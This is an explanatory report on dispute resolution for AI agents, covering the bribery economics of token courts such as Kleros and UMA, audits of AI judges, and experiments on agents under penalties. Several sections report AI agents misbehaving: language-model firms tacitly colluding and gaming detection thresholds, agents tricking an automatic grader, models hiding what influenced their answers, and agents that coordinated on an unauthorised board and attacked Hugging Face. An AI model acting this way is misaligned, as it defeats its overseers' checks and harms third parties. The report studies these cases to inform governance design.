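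Real courts stop after a few rounds, each more expensive than the last. Suppose a court starts with five judges, slightly more than doubles the panel at each appeal, and pays every judge $10. Whoever appeals deposits the new panel's pay and gets it back if they win. The last two columns show how likely an appeal must be to succeed before it is worth the money, considering each round separately.

| Round | Judges | Votes a briber needs | Cost of appealing | Chance needed to appeal over $60 | Chance needed to appeal over $400 |
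|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First appeal | 11 | 6 | $110 | 65% | 22% |
| Second appeal | 23 | 12 | $230 | 79% | 37% |
| Third appeal | 47 | 24 | $470 | 89% | 54% |

If a bribed vote costs $100, the data company could buy the first panel for $300, but the last would cost $2,400, more than it would spend to keep a $400 payment. The series of appeals therefore protects a furniture maker that received 200 invented companies and wants all its money back, because appealing makes sense even with a one in four chance of winning. It does little for a furniture maker with 30 stale entries and $60 at stake. By the third appeal, that company would need $470 to spare while it waited, and appealing would make sense only if it were almost certain of winning. If both sides had to deposit the fee, a richer opponent could keep appealing until the furniture maker ran out of cash.

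Larger panels may not raise the price of bribery as fast as the table suggests. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) studies bribes to cryptocurrency miners. A successful attack may make everyone's holdings less valuable, but a small miner's participation hardly changes whether the attack succeeds, so the miner will accept a bribe much smaller than their own loss from the attack.

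The same reasoning can apply to a token court. Say a corrupt ruling would reduce the value of each judge's tokens by $100. A judge's vote changes the ruling only if the others are evenly split. If the others vote at random, this happens 38 percent of the time in a panel of five and 12 percent of the time in a panel of 47. To offset the judges' expected losses, a briber would have to pay about $113 for three votes on the small panel and about $281 for 24 votes on the large one. Bribing the large panel therefore takes eight times as many votes but only two and a half times as much money.

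### Bonds for both sides and appeals paid by strangers

The blockchain company Nethermind analysed how large bonds should be in a court for Lido, a service that pools customers' money and has outside operators run Ethereum validators with it. The disputes would be about "white-label" operators, which have another company run their machines. An accuser would bring a case before a token court such as Kleros, and the losing side would pay the judges. Operators would have to post a bond before any dispute arose, because a company that lost a case might refuse to pay. Accusers would also post a bond, and would earn a reward if they won.

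Nethermind wants the operator's bond to be as small as possible while still accounting for the possibility of wrong rulings. In a hypothetical case, the judges cost $200, the accuser's reward is $1,000 and gathering the evidence costs $300. If the operator's bond pays for both the judges and the reward, it must be at least $1,200. The accuser's bond must be at least $200 to cover the judges.

The bond must also discourage people from accusing innocent operators in the hope that the judges will make a mistake. If the judges wrongly convict 10 percent of innocent operators, a false accusation loses money on average once the bond exceeds $111, so the $200 bond is enough. If they convict 20 percent, the bond has to exceed $250. But a bond above $2,500 would deter even an accuser who is right and has an 80 percent chance of winning.

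Nethermind discusses letting members of the public pay appeal fees, which would help a furniture maker with a good case but no cash. Suppose each side must raise $220 for the first appeal, twice the $110 that the judges cost. The winning side's backers share the combined $440 minus the judges' $110, getting back $1.50 for each dollar they put in. Strangers would profit on average by backing the furniture maker if its chance of winning was above two in three.

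This works much like a prediction market, where people trade bets on an event and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. But the backers profit by predicting the next panel's vote, so the system has the same weakness as paying judges for agreement. If everyone expects the panel to trust the data company's log, backers will put their money on the data company. The backers in this example can also make at most $110 between them, which is too little to pay someone to telephone 200 firms.

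Buterin expects AI to help with markets this small. According to Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024), he argues that a sophisticated trader won't do a detailed analysis for a few hundred dollars of profit, but that software could do it at much lower cost. Coinlive's *From prediction markets to info finance* reports that he thinks even a market with $10 of trading could then provide fairly good information. AI could certainly read the contract and the log for $10, but it would still need a way to find out whether the 30 firms had closed.

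### What it costs to bribe AgentCity's panel

AgentCity relies on its judges' stakes to prevent bribery. Ruan and Zhang set each panel member's stake at the value of the whole job divided by the number of members. For a $10,000 job and the recommended seven members, that is about $1,429 each. They assume that a briber must bribe two thirds of the panel, rounded up, and pay each bribed member the value of a full stake. Bribing five members would then cost $7,143, or 71 percent of the job's value. Because of the rounding, the figure is 80 percent for a panel of five and 67 percent for a panel of six or nine, which gives Ruan and Zhang's range of 67 to 80 percent. They conclude that bribery is "economically irrational".

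That is true for a party that would gain only a small part of the job's value. But a seller that delivered nothing would collect the entire $10,000 if the panel ruled for it, so it could pay the $7,143 and keep $2,857.

The real price of bribing a panel may be far lower. A member profits if the bribe exceeds their stake multiplied by the chance of losing it. AgentCity's rules require a two-thirds vote, or five votes out of seven, to take a member's stake. If five members accept bribes, the two honest ones don't have enough votes to punish them. If the bribed members think there is still a one in ten chance of losing their stakes some other way, about $714 in total is enough to bribe all five. If four votes can decide an ordinary case, the briber only needs to bribe four members.

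Ruan and Zhang's design also includes a watchdog mechanism. But even if the watchdog caught every bribed member and took their stakes, the cost of the bribes would rise only to $7,143, less than the seller's $10,000 gain. To deter the seller, each member would have to stake at least $2,000 if the watchdog caught every bribe, or $4,000 if it caught half. At $4,000 each, the panel would lock up $28,000 to judge a $10,000 job. It would be cheaper to delay the payment and cancel it if a bribe came to light.

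### Human checks on AI judges

Another approach is to let AI judge every case and have humans check some of the rulings, as httpi would. Buterin, whose method httpi borrows, assumes that people trust a certain human procedure but cannot afford to use it every time. In his method, AI models bet on what the humans would decide. Humans then review a random selection of cases, and models that bet wrong in those cases lose money.

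*Distilled Human Judgment Reifying AI Alignment*, a LessWrong post by an Ethereum Foundation employee, compares this to a teacher who has 1,000 assignments but can grade only 100. Models grade all of them, and the teacher uses the 100 grades to decide which models to trust. The post announces two competitions that use the method, one to distribute money among Ethereum's open-source projects and one to identify crypto wallets that belong to bots. Neither involves a party that can bribe the models' operators to win a particular case.

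The method weakens the free bribe because an AI judge loses money by disagreeing with the humans, whatever the other AI judges do. Expecting the others to take a bribe is therefore no longer a reason to take it. But the humans also need protection, because if they are paid for agreeing with each other, someone can offer them the same bribe.

To deter an ordinary bribe, the judge's expected loss must be at least as large as the bribe:

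audit probability × loss if caught ≥ bribe

Humans must therefore review a share of cases at least equal to the bribe divided by the judge's loss if caught. That loss includes the stake and, if the court bans judges it catches, can also include future income. On a $400 job, a seller that delivered nothing could offer up to $400 to a judge who decides alone. If it had to bribe three of five judges, it could offer each about $133.

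| Bribe per judge | Audit rate if a caught judge loses $500 | Audit rate if a caught judge loses $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10% | 1% |
| $133 | 27% | 3% |
| $400 | 80% | 8% |

A court that reviews the same share of all cases is therefore weakest where the most money is at stake. That is why httpi's plan to review a larger share of serious cases makes sense. The court must also wait until the AI judges have committed to their answers before choosing which cases humans will review. Otherwise, a judge could rule honestly in those cases and sell its rulings in the rest.

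These figures assume that reviewers are always right. If they instead contradict 90 percent of bribed rulings and 10 percent of honest ones, only the 80-point difference deters bribery, so the audit rate needed to deter a $50 bribe with a $500 loss rises from 10 to 12.5 percent. An honest judge then loses an average of $6.25 per case to reviewers' mistakes. Three such judges would need $18.75 in total to break even, more than twice the $8 that ADRP's judges share on a $400 job.

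Reviewers' habits and error rate both matter. If reviewers rarely telephone anyone and usually trust the seller's log, AI judges will make money by trusting it too.

The court could also review cases on request. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”* describes a version in which anyone can trigger a spot check of a model by a human jury. This directs human attention to suspicious rulings, but it misses rulings that nobody questions, which random reviews can cover.

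Finding the reviewers may be the hardest part. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, about an app that collects human judgements on the value of open-source projects, reports that getting busy experts to volunteer their judgement at scale is very hard, even with a well-designed app. A court with 10,000 disputes a day and a 10 percent audit rate would need 1,000 reviews a day. At half an hour each, these would require more than 60 people working full time. Checking a list of 200 suppliers would take longer than half an hour.

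## Experiments and incident reports on agents acting together

Deposits and fines work only if agents respond to them. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026) tested this in a simulated market by comparing a written ban on collusion with a system that detected collusion and took the offenders' money.

### Two firms that can divide a market

Language models ran two firms that sold the same two products. Each round, each firm decided how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and prices fell as combined output rose. Economists call this Cournot competition. The firms could not send each other messages, but each saw past quantities, prices and profits and kept notes for itself.

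The game comes from a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which one firm could make product A for $40 and product B for $50, and the other firm had the opposite costs. If the firms compete, both make some of each product. Under the reported demand figures, each product then sells for about $63 and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800. The firms can reach this split without either proposing it, if each notices that its profits rise when it withdraws from one product and its rival withdraws from the other.

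Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the models GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played against a copy of itself and against both of the others, which made six pairings. Each pairing played 15 runs under each of three conditions, for 90 runs per condition.

In the first condition, each firm's only instruction was to maximise its long-run profit. In the second, the instructions also prohibited coordinating output, dividing up products and restricting production to raise prices, and warned that the firm's decisions might be monitored. Firms faced no consequences for ignoring the ban.

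In the third condition, ordinary software checked the quantities every round for signs of collusion, such as firms changing output together or each specialising in one product. It first issued a warning, and after that it could take 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, with a minimum fine of $200. As a last resort, it could suspend the firm and set its output to zero. A firm that returned to competitive behaviour for two rounds earned a credit towards a lower fine. The software recorded each step in a log that nobody could alter. Each firm also received a notice every round with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

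Under the figures above, each firm gains about $356 a round by dividing the market. By the deterrence formula, a 35 percent fine on $1,800 outweighs that gain only if the firm is fined in at least 56 percent of the rounds in which it divides the market. With a 100 percent fine, 20 percent of those rounds is enough.

### The written ban and the enforced one

The researchers measured concentration (how far a single firm dominated each product) and specialisation (how unevenly each firm spread its output over the two products). They compared both with the levels that competition would produce and combined the results into a collusion score from 0 (no sign) to 4 (severe).

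| | No governance | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

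The written ban made almost no difference on average, and its effect depended on the model. Grok-4 Fast's score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when it played against itself, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the score in all six pairings.

Scores varied by about one point between runs in the same condition. Runs of the same pairing share models and instructions, so they are not fully independent. If each pairing counts as one observation, the probability of the enforcement effect arising by chance is about 3 percent, the lowest this test can give with six pairings. Treating all the runs as independent puts that probability far below one in a billion, which overstates the evidence.

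Enforcement mostly worked by punishing collusion after it had started. The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and acted in 81 of the 90 runs. In those runs the first sanction took effect around the fifth round. No run in any condition scored 0, although a score of 1 may reflect only a small deviation from the competitive level.

Two copies of one model were no better at dividing the market than two different models. Without governance, the three same-model pairings averaged 2.98 and the three mixed pairings averaged 3.22. So using different models, one of the remedies Idowu and colleagues list, would not have prevented collusion in this market.

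### What the simulated market leaves out

The third condition added both fines and notices, sent every round, instructing the firms to diversify their products. The written ban stayed the same throughout. None of the three conditions used the notices without the fines, so part of the improvement may come from repeated, specific advice.

The software also fined firms for much the same things that the researchers used to measure collusion. A firm could lower its score by staying just below the thresholds while keeping prices high. Profits were 16 percent lower than with no governance, but some of that drop came from fines, so the figure doesn't measure how much buyers would have saved. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

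A real court would also know much less than the researchers did. They could calculate the competitive outcome because they had set the costs and the demand, and they adjusted the penalties in trial runs of the same game before the main experiment. A court judging the five sellers of supplier lists would have no such benchmark and would have to deal with offences nobody had defined in advance.

No judge took part in the simulation either. A firm could earn back its good standing but could not contest a fine, and the study does not report how often firms were penalized wrongly. It therefore supports automatic penalties for a pattern that software can measure, but it did not test hearings.

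### AgentCity's experiment has no published results yet

AgentCity's designers were still running a larger comparison of written and enforced rules when they described it in April. They registered their predictions in advance and promised the results in a later revision.

In the main experiment, 200 agents share a pool of resources and work through ten projects over 200 rounds. The designers set 60 percent of the agents to be cooperative, 25 percent self-interested and 15 percent hostile. One version has no rules, a second puts rules in the agents' instructions, a third enforces them through smart contracts, and a fourth adds financial incentives and simulated judges. Each version runs ten times. A second experiment varies the number of agents from 50 to 1,000 but compares only the first and last versions, so it cannot show which part of the system helps in a large group.

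Halfway through the main experiment, 15 more hostile agents arrive, and five of them vote as a bloc. The designers predict that their software will identify at least 80 percent of such blocs within two voting sessions. The test is easy because the five submit identical rankings. An additional analysis would cover blocs that agree only on their top three choices or only on their first.

Ten runs are too few to test this prediction. Under the plan, a result is significant only if software that catches half of all blocs would do at least as well less than 0.83 percent of the time. Such software would catch nine or more blocs out of ten about 1.1 percent of the time, so a result would be significant only if all ten were caught. Software that catches 90 percent of blocs would catch all ten in only 35 percent of experiments, well below the 80 percent stated in the plan.

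Another prediction is that sanctions will start early and then become rarer as owners correct their agents. Sanctions would also become rarer if hostile agents learned to avoid detection, so the designers would need to check whether misconduct fell too.

### Agents that share a resource

AgentCity's plan draws on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people manage shared resources such as fisheries without an outside authority. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (2013, first published in 1992) tested groups that could talk, groups that could punish each other, and groups that could do both. They concluded that self-governance is possible.

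In *Behavior in Silico*, Dante rebuilt this experiment with language models and reports that they reproduced its central results. He then varied the models, instructions, property rights and governance rules, and added hostile agents. The replication is encouraging for courts that rely on agents punishing each other, but the original experiment is famous, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of how participants are expected to behave.

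A different game gave the opposite result. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the giver loses 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole receives 1.6. Allowing players to punish each other raises humans' final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the language models' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Some models punished the most generous player in the first round, when there was no behaviour from earlier rounds to punish.

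Punishment may work better if it takes back what the offender gained. *Restitution Over Deterrence* put a greedy outsider into a simulated fishery, and the fish ran out within two or three rounds. When the other agents could vote to return the outsider's catch to the water immediately, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families. Expelling the outsider or returning the catch later worked less well. The experiment used only eight runs, but it supports holding payment in escrow, where a ruling can reverse the gain at once.

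Agents may also refuse to adopt rules they need. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery could write their own laws, including penalties for overfishing. They proposed laws that would have saved the group, some by removing members, but rejected these laws in votes. AgentCity would avoid part of this problem because humans set its minimum stakes.

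### Larger fines, likelier audits

Several 2026 studies vary the size of a penalty or the chance of detection. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The assistant had to buy toner, and a regulation required it to use an environmentally certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800.

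When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models obeyed it every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, which equals the saving from breaking the rule. Breaking it therefore saves money on average unless a fine is certain. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent and Gemma 4 31B's from 100 to 48 percent, while five models still obeyed every time. The researchers compare this to a study of daycare centres in which fining parents for late pickups led more of them to come late, because they treated the fine as a price.

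The written rule did far better here than in the Cournot market. A supplier either has the certificate or doesn't, whereas a firm can gradually start dividing a market without an obvious moment when it breaks the rule. The Cournot firms also saw their profits respond each round. For a digital court, the toner experiment suggests that announcing a weak penalty can be worse than announcing only the rule, at least for some models. But the experiment raised the size of the fine and the likelihood of an audit together, so it can't separate their effects, and nobody collected a fine.

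Agents may also fail to work out what a penalty implies. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to report what had influenced their answers. It used two audit rules, one that gave the highest payoff for hiding these influences and one that gave it for honesty. Models that saw a table of payoffs almost always chose the report with the highest payoff. Models that saw only a description of the rule chose honesty much less often, even when it had the highest payoff. A court that wants to deter agents may therefore have to tell them how much they would lose on average from a violation, and that loss should exceed the gain.

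In Becker's theory, a 20 percent chance of a $100 fine deters as well as a 2 percent chance of a $1,000 fine. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this on small models during training in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. The training system rewarded answers that looked good and fined those that random audits found to be worse than they looked. At the same average fine, raising the audit rate from 2 to 20 percent improved the models' win rate by about four percentage points, according to independent AI judges. Rare audits with large fines were barely better than no audits. This supports frequent checks, at least where rulings feed back into training.

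*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) varies how often buyers detect lies and how often they complain about honest sellers. Its reputation rule allows slightly more complaints than an honest seller would receive. If buyers complain about 5 percent of honest claims and 30 percent of false ones, and the rule allows a complaint rate of 6 percent, a seller can lie in 4 percent of its claims without losing reputation, because 0.04 × 30% + 0.96 × 5% = 6%. If buyers instead complain about 20 percent of honest claims and still 30 percent of false ones, and the limit rises proportionally to 24 percent, the seller can lie in 40 percent of its claims.

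In the study's calculations, the harm a perfectly calculating liar could do rose from 0.023 to 0.088 when detection fell to 30 percent, and to 0.125 when false complaints quadrupled to 20 percent. Real language models told to exploit the tolerance were much clumsier, lying in 47 to 77 percent of cases and ruining their reputations.

None of these experiments lets a penalised agent appeal. Whether appeals make agents more honest, or just give them another way to delay a penalty, remains untested.

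### Whistleblowers with nowhere to go

Clark's newsletter *Import AI 472* describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems and told them that cheating was forbidden and would earn zero credit. After 57 minutes the group had solved 37 problems, and one agent found a way to trick the automatic grader. Within another 27 minutes the trick had spread and the grader had marked the other 34 problems as solved.

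Most of the agents, 62 percent, never noticed the trick. Nine percent exploited it, and another 5 percent joined in after hesitating. Some agents decided that the threat of zero credit was a bluff after seeing false proofs pass. Others gave up on honest work because cheaters kept finishing the problems first.

The remaining 24 percent refused to cheat and protested. They filed bug reports, warned others on a public message board and asked the organisers to disqualify the offenders, and one went on strike. They protested more than the theory of rewards for informers would predict, since nobody had offered them anything. But nobody was reading the reports as they came in, and the agents could not remove false proofs or punish the cheats. A digital court could have given them a place to file a complaint, but a panel with ADRP's four-hour deadline could easily have ruled after the last problem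 was gone. The court would also have needed the power to freeze the results while it decided.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

In mid-June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, according to Clark. They were working on a web-search task and used the wiki to ask each other for answers and pool results. Activity dropped sharply a day after OpenAI found out. The coordination was visible because the agents wrote openly, but the link to OpenAI rested on their own claim. Another company's agents could have made the same claim just as easily, so a court would have needed OpenAI's confirmation or a signed identity to establish who owned them.

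A month later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a fuller account on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how a test scored them.

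No digital court was involved, so we can only infer how these findings would apply to one. Hugging Face was the obvious complainant, and it could have shown that an attack had occurred. But it had no contract with the agents and no deposit to claim, and it might not have known whom to accuse until 20 July. Signed identities like those httpi proposes could have shortened those nine days, provided the agents had used them during the attack.

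A fine on the agents would probably have changed little. If each of the 700 had posted a $100 deposit, the court could have taken $70,000, all of it OpenAI's money. Correlated slashing could not have raised that sum, because it can take no more than the full deposit. The agents were pursuing a test score, so a penalty would have had to affect that score or their later training to influence them. A large fine on OpenAI could have given it a stronger reason to monitor the agents. The 500 or so agents that did not join the attack might also have been useful witnesses, as the protesters in DeepMind's experiment would have been if someone had been reading their reports.

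The incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took longer to surface. The access happened in June 2026, and notice came two to four months later, in September. The portal's operator and anyone whose records were affected would be the natural complainants, but they can't file a case about access they don't know about. By September, httpi's participants would have deleted their logs, and ADRP's longest period for objections would have expired. A bigger fine for the access would not have brought earlier notice, and might have given an owner more reason to keep quiet. A fine that grew with each day of silence would have encouraged earlier notice, but only from an owner who knew what its agents had done.

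## What running token courts cost and how they have failed

Two blockchain systems have been deciding real disputes for years. Kleros draws small juries, which have ruled on escrow payments, insurance claims and entries in online lists. UMA lets everyone who holds its token vote on contested facts, and the prediction market Polymarket uses it to decide who has won a bet. The parties are mostly human, but a court for agents would also have to pay its judges, keep delays short and stop large token holders from controlling the result.

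### How Kleros chooses and pays jurors

Kleros launched in 2018 and can hear a case only if the parties agreed beforehand to use it, often in the smart contract that holds their money. If the furniture maker and the data company had agreed to this, the furniture maker would file its complaint in a subcourt, a branch of Kleros that handles one type of dispute. *An Efficient and Decentralized Blockchain-based Commercial Alternative (Full Version)* (2022) describes a marketplace design that uses Kleros, in which the complainant also pays the jurors' fee when filing.

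People who want to serve as jurors stake Kleros's token, PNK, in the subcourt. Software then draws the jury at random, and a larger stake improves the chance of selection. The jurors study the evidence and vote in secret, and the option with the most votes wins. According to *Accord* (2026), a paper on a rival court, jurors who voted for the winning option receive the fees, plus the stakes that the other jurors lose. Kleros therefore pays jurors to agree with each other, and the P + epsilon bribe exploits this incentive.

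Each appeal doubles the number of jurors and adds one, so a case that starts with three jurors moves to seven and then 15. Drawing jurors at random gives some protection against a large token holder. The table shows how often one holder would get a majority of the seats if software drew each seat separately, with each holder's chance proportional to their stake.

| Holder's share of the subcourt's stake | Jury of 3 | Jury of 7 | Jury of 15 |
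|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | 7% | 2% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% | 79% |

Appeals help against a holder with a quarter of the stake, but they make matters worse if one holder has most of it. This is a particular risk in specialised subcourts, where Kyriakides and colleagues warn that the pool of jurors may be small. An appeal that stayed in such a subcourt would favour whoever dominated it. As a last defence against someone who buys most of the tokens, Kleros lets honest users fork the court and continue with a separate copy.

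### The record of Kleros

By March 2023 Kleros had decided more than 1,500 disputes, according to *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023). It had been hearing cases since 2019, so it averaged about one a day. Aragon Court, which worked in almost the same way, had decided fewer than 50. These cases show that strangers will serve as jurors for money, but a court for agents might need juries for thousands of cases a day.

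Many of the cases also differ from the furniture maker's. Kleros jurors often decide whether a token or service provider meets the criteria for a curated list. This is similar to checking work against acceptance criteria, but nobody has necessarily paid for work or lost money. Escrow and freelance disputes are closer to what an agent court would hear.

Kyriakides and colleagues report that simple cases usually take days or weeks and often cost much less than litigation. Users must also pay transaction fees, use a crypto wallet and cope with changes in the token's price. The wallet should be less of an obstacle for agents, since many can already make payments. But an agent that deals in dollars would still need protection from a fall in the token's value while its case was open.

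The jurors are a more serious concern. Some serve mainly to earn a return on their tokens, and may hurry through small cases where a mistake costs them little. People who can afford large stakes often dominate the pool. Jurors also tend to be familiar with crypto, which doesn't qualify them to judge a market report or a medical dataset. And they don't always give detailed reasons. If the data company lost, it might never learn how the jury had interpreted "up to date", so it couldn't write better terms for its next sale.

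### How UMA avoids voting on most questions

UMA saves money by assuming that an answer is right unless someone objects. For the supplier list, the data company could post a bond and propose the answer "the file meets the criteria". The answer would stand unless the furniture maker posted its own bond to dispute it within a fixed period, which *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives as two hours to two days. If a dispute goes to a vote, token holders have 48 to 96 hours to decide, and those who vote with the losing side forfeit part of their stake. There is no jury, and each holder's votes are proportional to the tokens they hold.

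Polymarket adds another step. The first dispute normally cancels the proposed answer and lets someone propose a new one, and only a further dispute can send the question to a vote. This lets people correct an obvious mistake without a vote, but someone who wants a vote may have to wait through two rounds of proposals.

*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) gives the most detailed record. Up to the end of November 2025, people had proposed 159,447 answers on Polymarket and disputed 1,604 of them, or 1 percent. Only 253 of these disputes were over a replacement answer, the kind of dispute that can go to a vote. That is 0.16 percent of all proposals, close to the 0.2 percent of betting contracts that Polymarket says go to a vote.

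Undisputed answers typically became final within ten minutes of the objection period ending. After a dispute over a replacement answer, the median wait was 2.8 to 3.7 days, depending on the software version.

UMA's method suits Polymarket because one ruling settles every bet on a question. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a reprint of a May 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a Canadian who bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not agree to a ceasefire. When Israel reached a truce with the Lebanese government, traders disagreed about whether it counted. A single vote would decide the Canadian's bet and all the others, with millions of dollars at stake. In paid agent work, each supplier list would usually need a separate ruling.

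### Votes that large holders may have decided

In March 2025, one actor with about 25 percent of UMA's voting power changed the result of a $7 million Polymarket bet, according to *Accord*. The bet was on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with US President Donald Trump before April. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a report by The Block that Polymarket called the episode an "unprecedented" attack.

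A quarter of the votes can sway a result if other voters follow. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets on blockchains, points out that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth after seeing a large holder back the wrong answer, because they lose money if they end up in the minority. When the survey appeared, five wallets controlled 45.6 percent of the votes and 13 controlled more than 65 percent, enough to pass a result on their own.

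UMA's design assumes that buying control of a vote would cost more than anyone could gain from it. But people who already own the tokens don't have to buy them. They risk a penalty if they lose the vote, and their tokens may fall in price if users stop trusting the court.

A larger dispute followed that summer, when traders bet over $200 million on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) recounts that some traders called this a suit, while others objected that the pieces didn't match or that he wore no tie. Token holders ruled "no", and traders complained that a few voters had too much power. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied that anyone had manipulated the vote. This case is weaker evidence of abuse than the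 mineral deal, because an honest voter could have chosen either answer.

Bad wording has caused disputes since then. Dina reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (June 2026) that traders were arguing over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace. Traders also bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. It sold 32 bitcoin in the last days of May but announced the sale on 1 June. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026), one side argued that the date of the sale mattered. Polymarket replied that nothing had confirmed the sale before the deadline. The words "up to date" in the supplier list contract raise the same problem.

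Polymarket published its view during the Strategy dispute. Question creators had issued 1,549 official clarifications by the end of November 2025, according to Nechepurenko, nearly all of them after the question had opened. A clarification can prevent a pointless dispute, but in paid work the equivalent would be the marketplace explaining what "up to date" means after the buyer has paid.

### Voters with money on the result

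The Wall Street Journal found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes. It could link at least 60 percent of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one in five disputes over the past year, more than 300 in total, at least one voter had bet on the result. UMA doesn't forbid this, though most courts would remove a judge who had bet on the case. The figure doesn't measure how often such a voter changed the outcome.

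A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA told the newspaper that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. Such evidence would be hard to find, since most voters are anonymous. Polymarket's spokeswoman stressed that few contracts go to a vote and said that UMA spreads the power to decide over many people. That small share is reassuring for an ordinary user, but by October 2025 traders had put $972 million through the markets that Wen and colleagues identified as disputed.

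Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, admitted in March 2026 that the process was "messy" and promised improvements without giving details. By August 2025, Polymarket was already using a newer version of UMA's software that can restrict who proposes answers to an approved list. In Nechepurenko's data, users disputed 0.3 percent of proposals under this version, compared with 2.6 percent under one of the older versions. More careful proposers may explain the drop, but the bets may also have been easier to settle. In November 2025, a single address submitted 45 percent of the proposals under the new version. The approved list does not address the concentration of votes, which the Journal's investigation still found months later.

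### Penalties without a hearing

UMA and Kleros ask people to consider a dispute, but blockchain networks rarely do so when they penalise their own validators. *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks* (Alston, Bugge and Lehr, 2025), which the Ethereum Foundation funded, studied proof-of-stake networks among the 100 largest cryptocurrencies and a few smaller ones with unusual rules. It found that slashing is predominantly automatic, with software detecting an offence from a fixed list and taking the validator's money. Due process and appeals exist only "in limited instances". One exception is a network called Q, where a group of human overseers can propose a penalty and choose its size.

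Penalties are similar across networks. Of 75 networks that take a percentage of the stake for signing conflicting blocks, 63 take between 4 and 6 percent. For being offline, 65 of 79 networks take at most 0.25 percent. Alston and colleagues suspect that many designers copied these numbers, partly because networks often start from the same software.

For a validator with the minimum stake, the penalty for signing conflicting blocks is about $52 or less on three fifths of the networks and $375,600 on the network with the highest penalty. A designer who copied the usual 5 percent for an agent court therefore wouldn't know whether the penalty, which would be $5 on a $100 deposit, exceeded the gain from cheating.

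Validators can use better equipment to reduce the risk of losing their stake through an honest mistake, and some companies advertise that they have never lost stake this way. A seller of supplier lists has less control over whether a court misreads its terms, so it needs a hearing more.

Validators usually have to wait before they can withdraw their stakes, which leaves time to discover an offence. Among networks with a withdrawal delay, three fifths set it at 14 days or less, and the longest is 28 days. If the furniture maker found 20 more dead entries a month after delivery, even the longest delay would have ended.

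### What a $5, a $400 and a $50,000 dispute would cost

The price of a dispute varies in both courts, so the table uses invented amounts. The Kleros figures are based on three jurors receiving $10 each, a complainant who never gets these fees back, and an appeal that adds seven jurors at the same rate. The UMA figures are based on a $500 bond, which the complainant gets back only by winning. A complaint makes financial sense when the chance of winning the full amount is above the percentage shown.

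| Court | $5 dispute | $400 dispute | $50,000 dispute | Time to a ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleros, one jury ($30) | Never | 8% | 0.06% | Days or weeks |
| Kleros, with one appeal ($100) | Never | 25% | 0.2% | Longer |
| UMA, one vote ($500 bond) | 99% | 56% | 1% | 2–4 days of voting, after the objection period |

Neither court can handle a single $5 dispute. If UMA lowered its bond to $1.25, a buyer would need only a 20 percent chance of winning for a dispute to be worthwhile, but few token holders would read the evidence in a case that small. A shared ruling might work if 1,000 buyers had each paid $5 for the same bad list. Together they would have $5,000 at stake, so a $500 bond would be worth posting with a 9 percent chance of winning.

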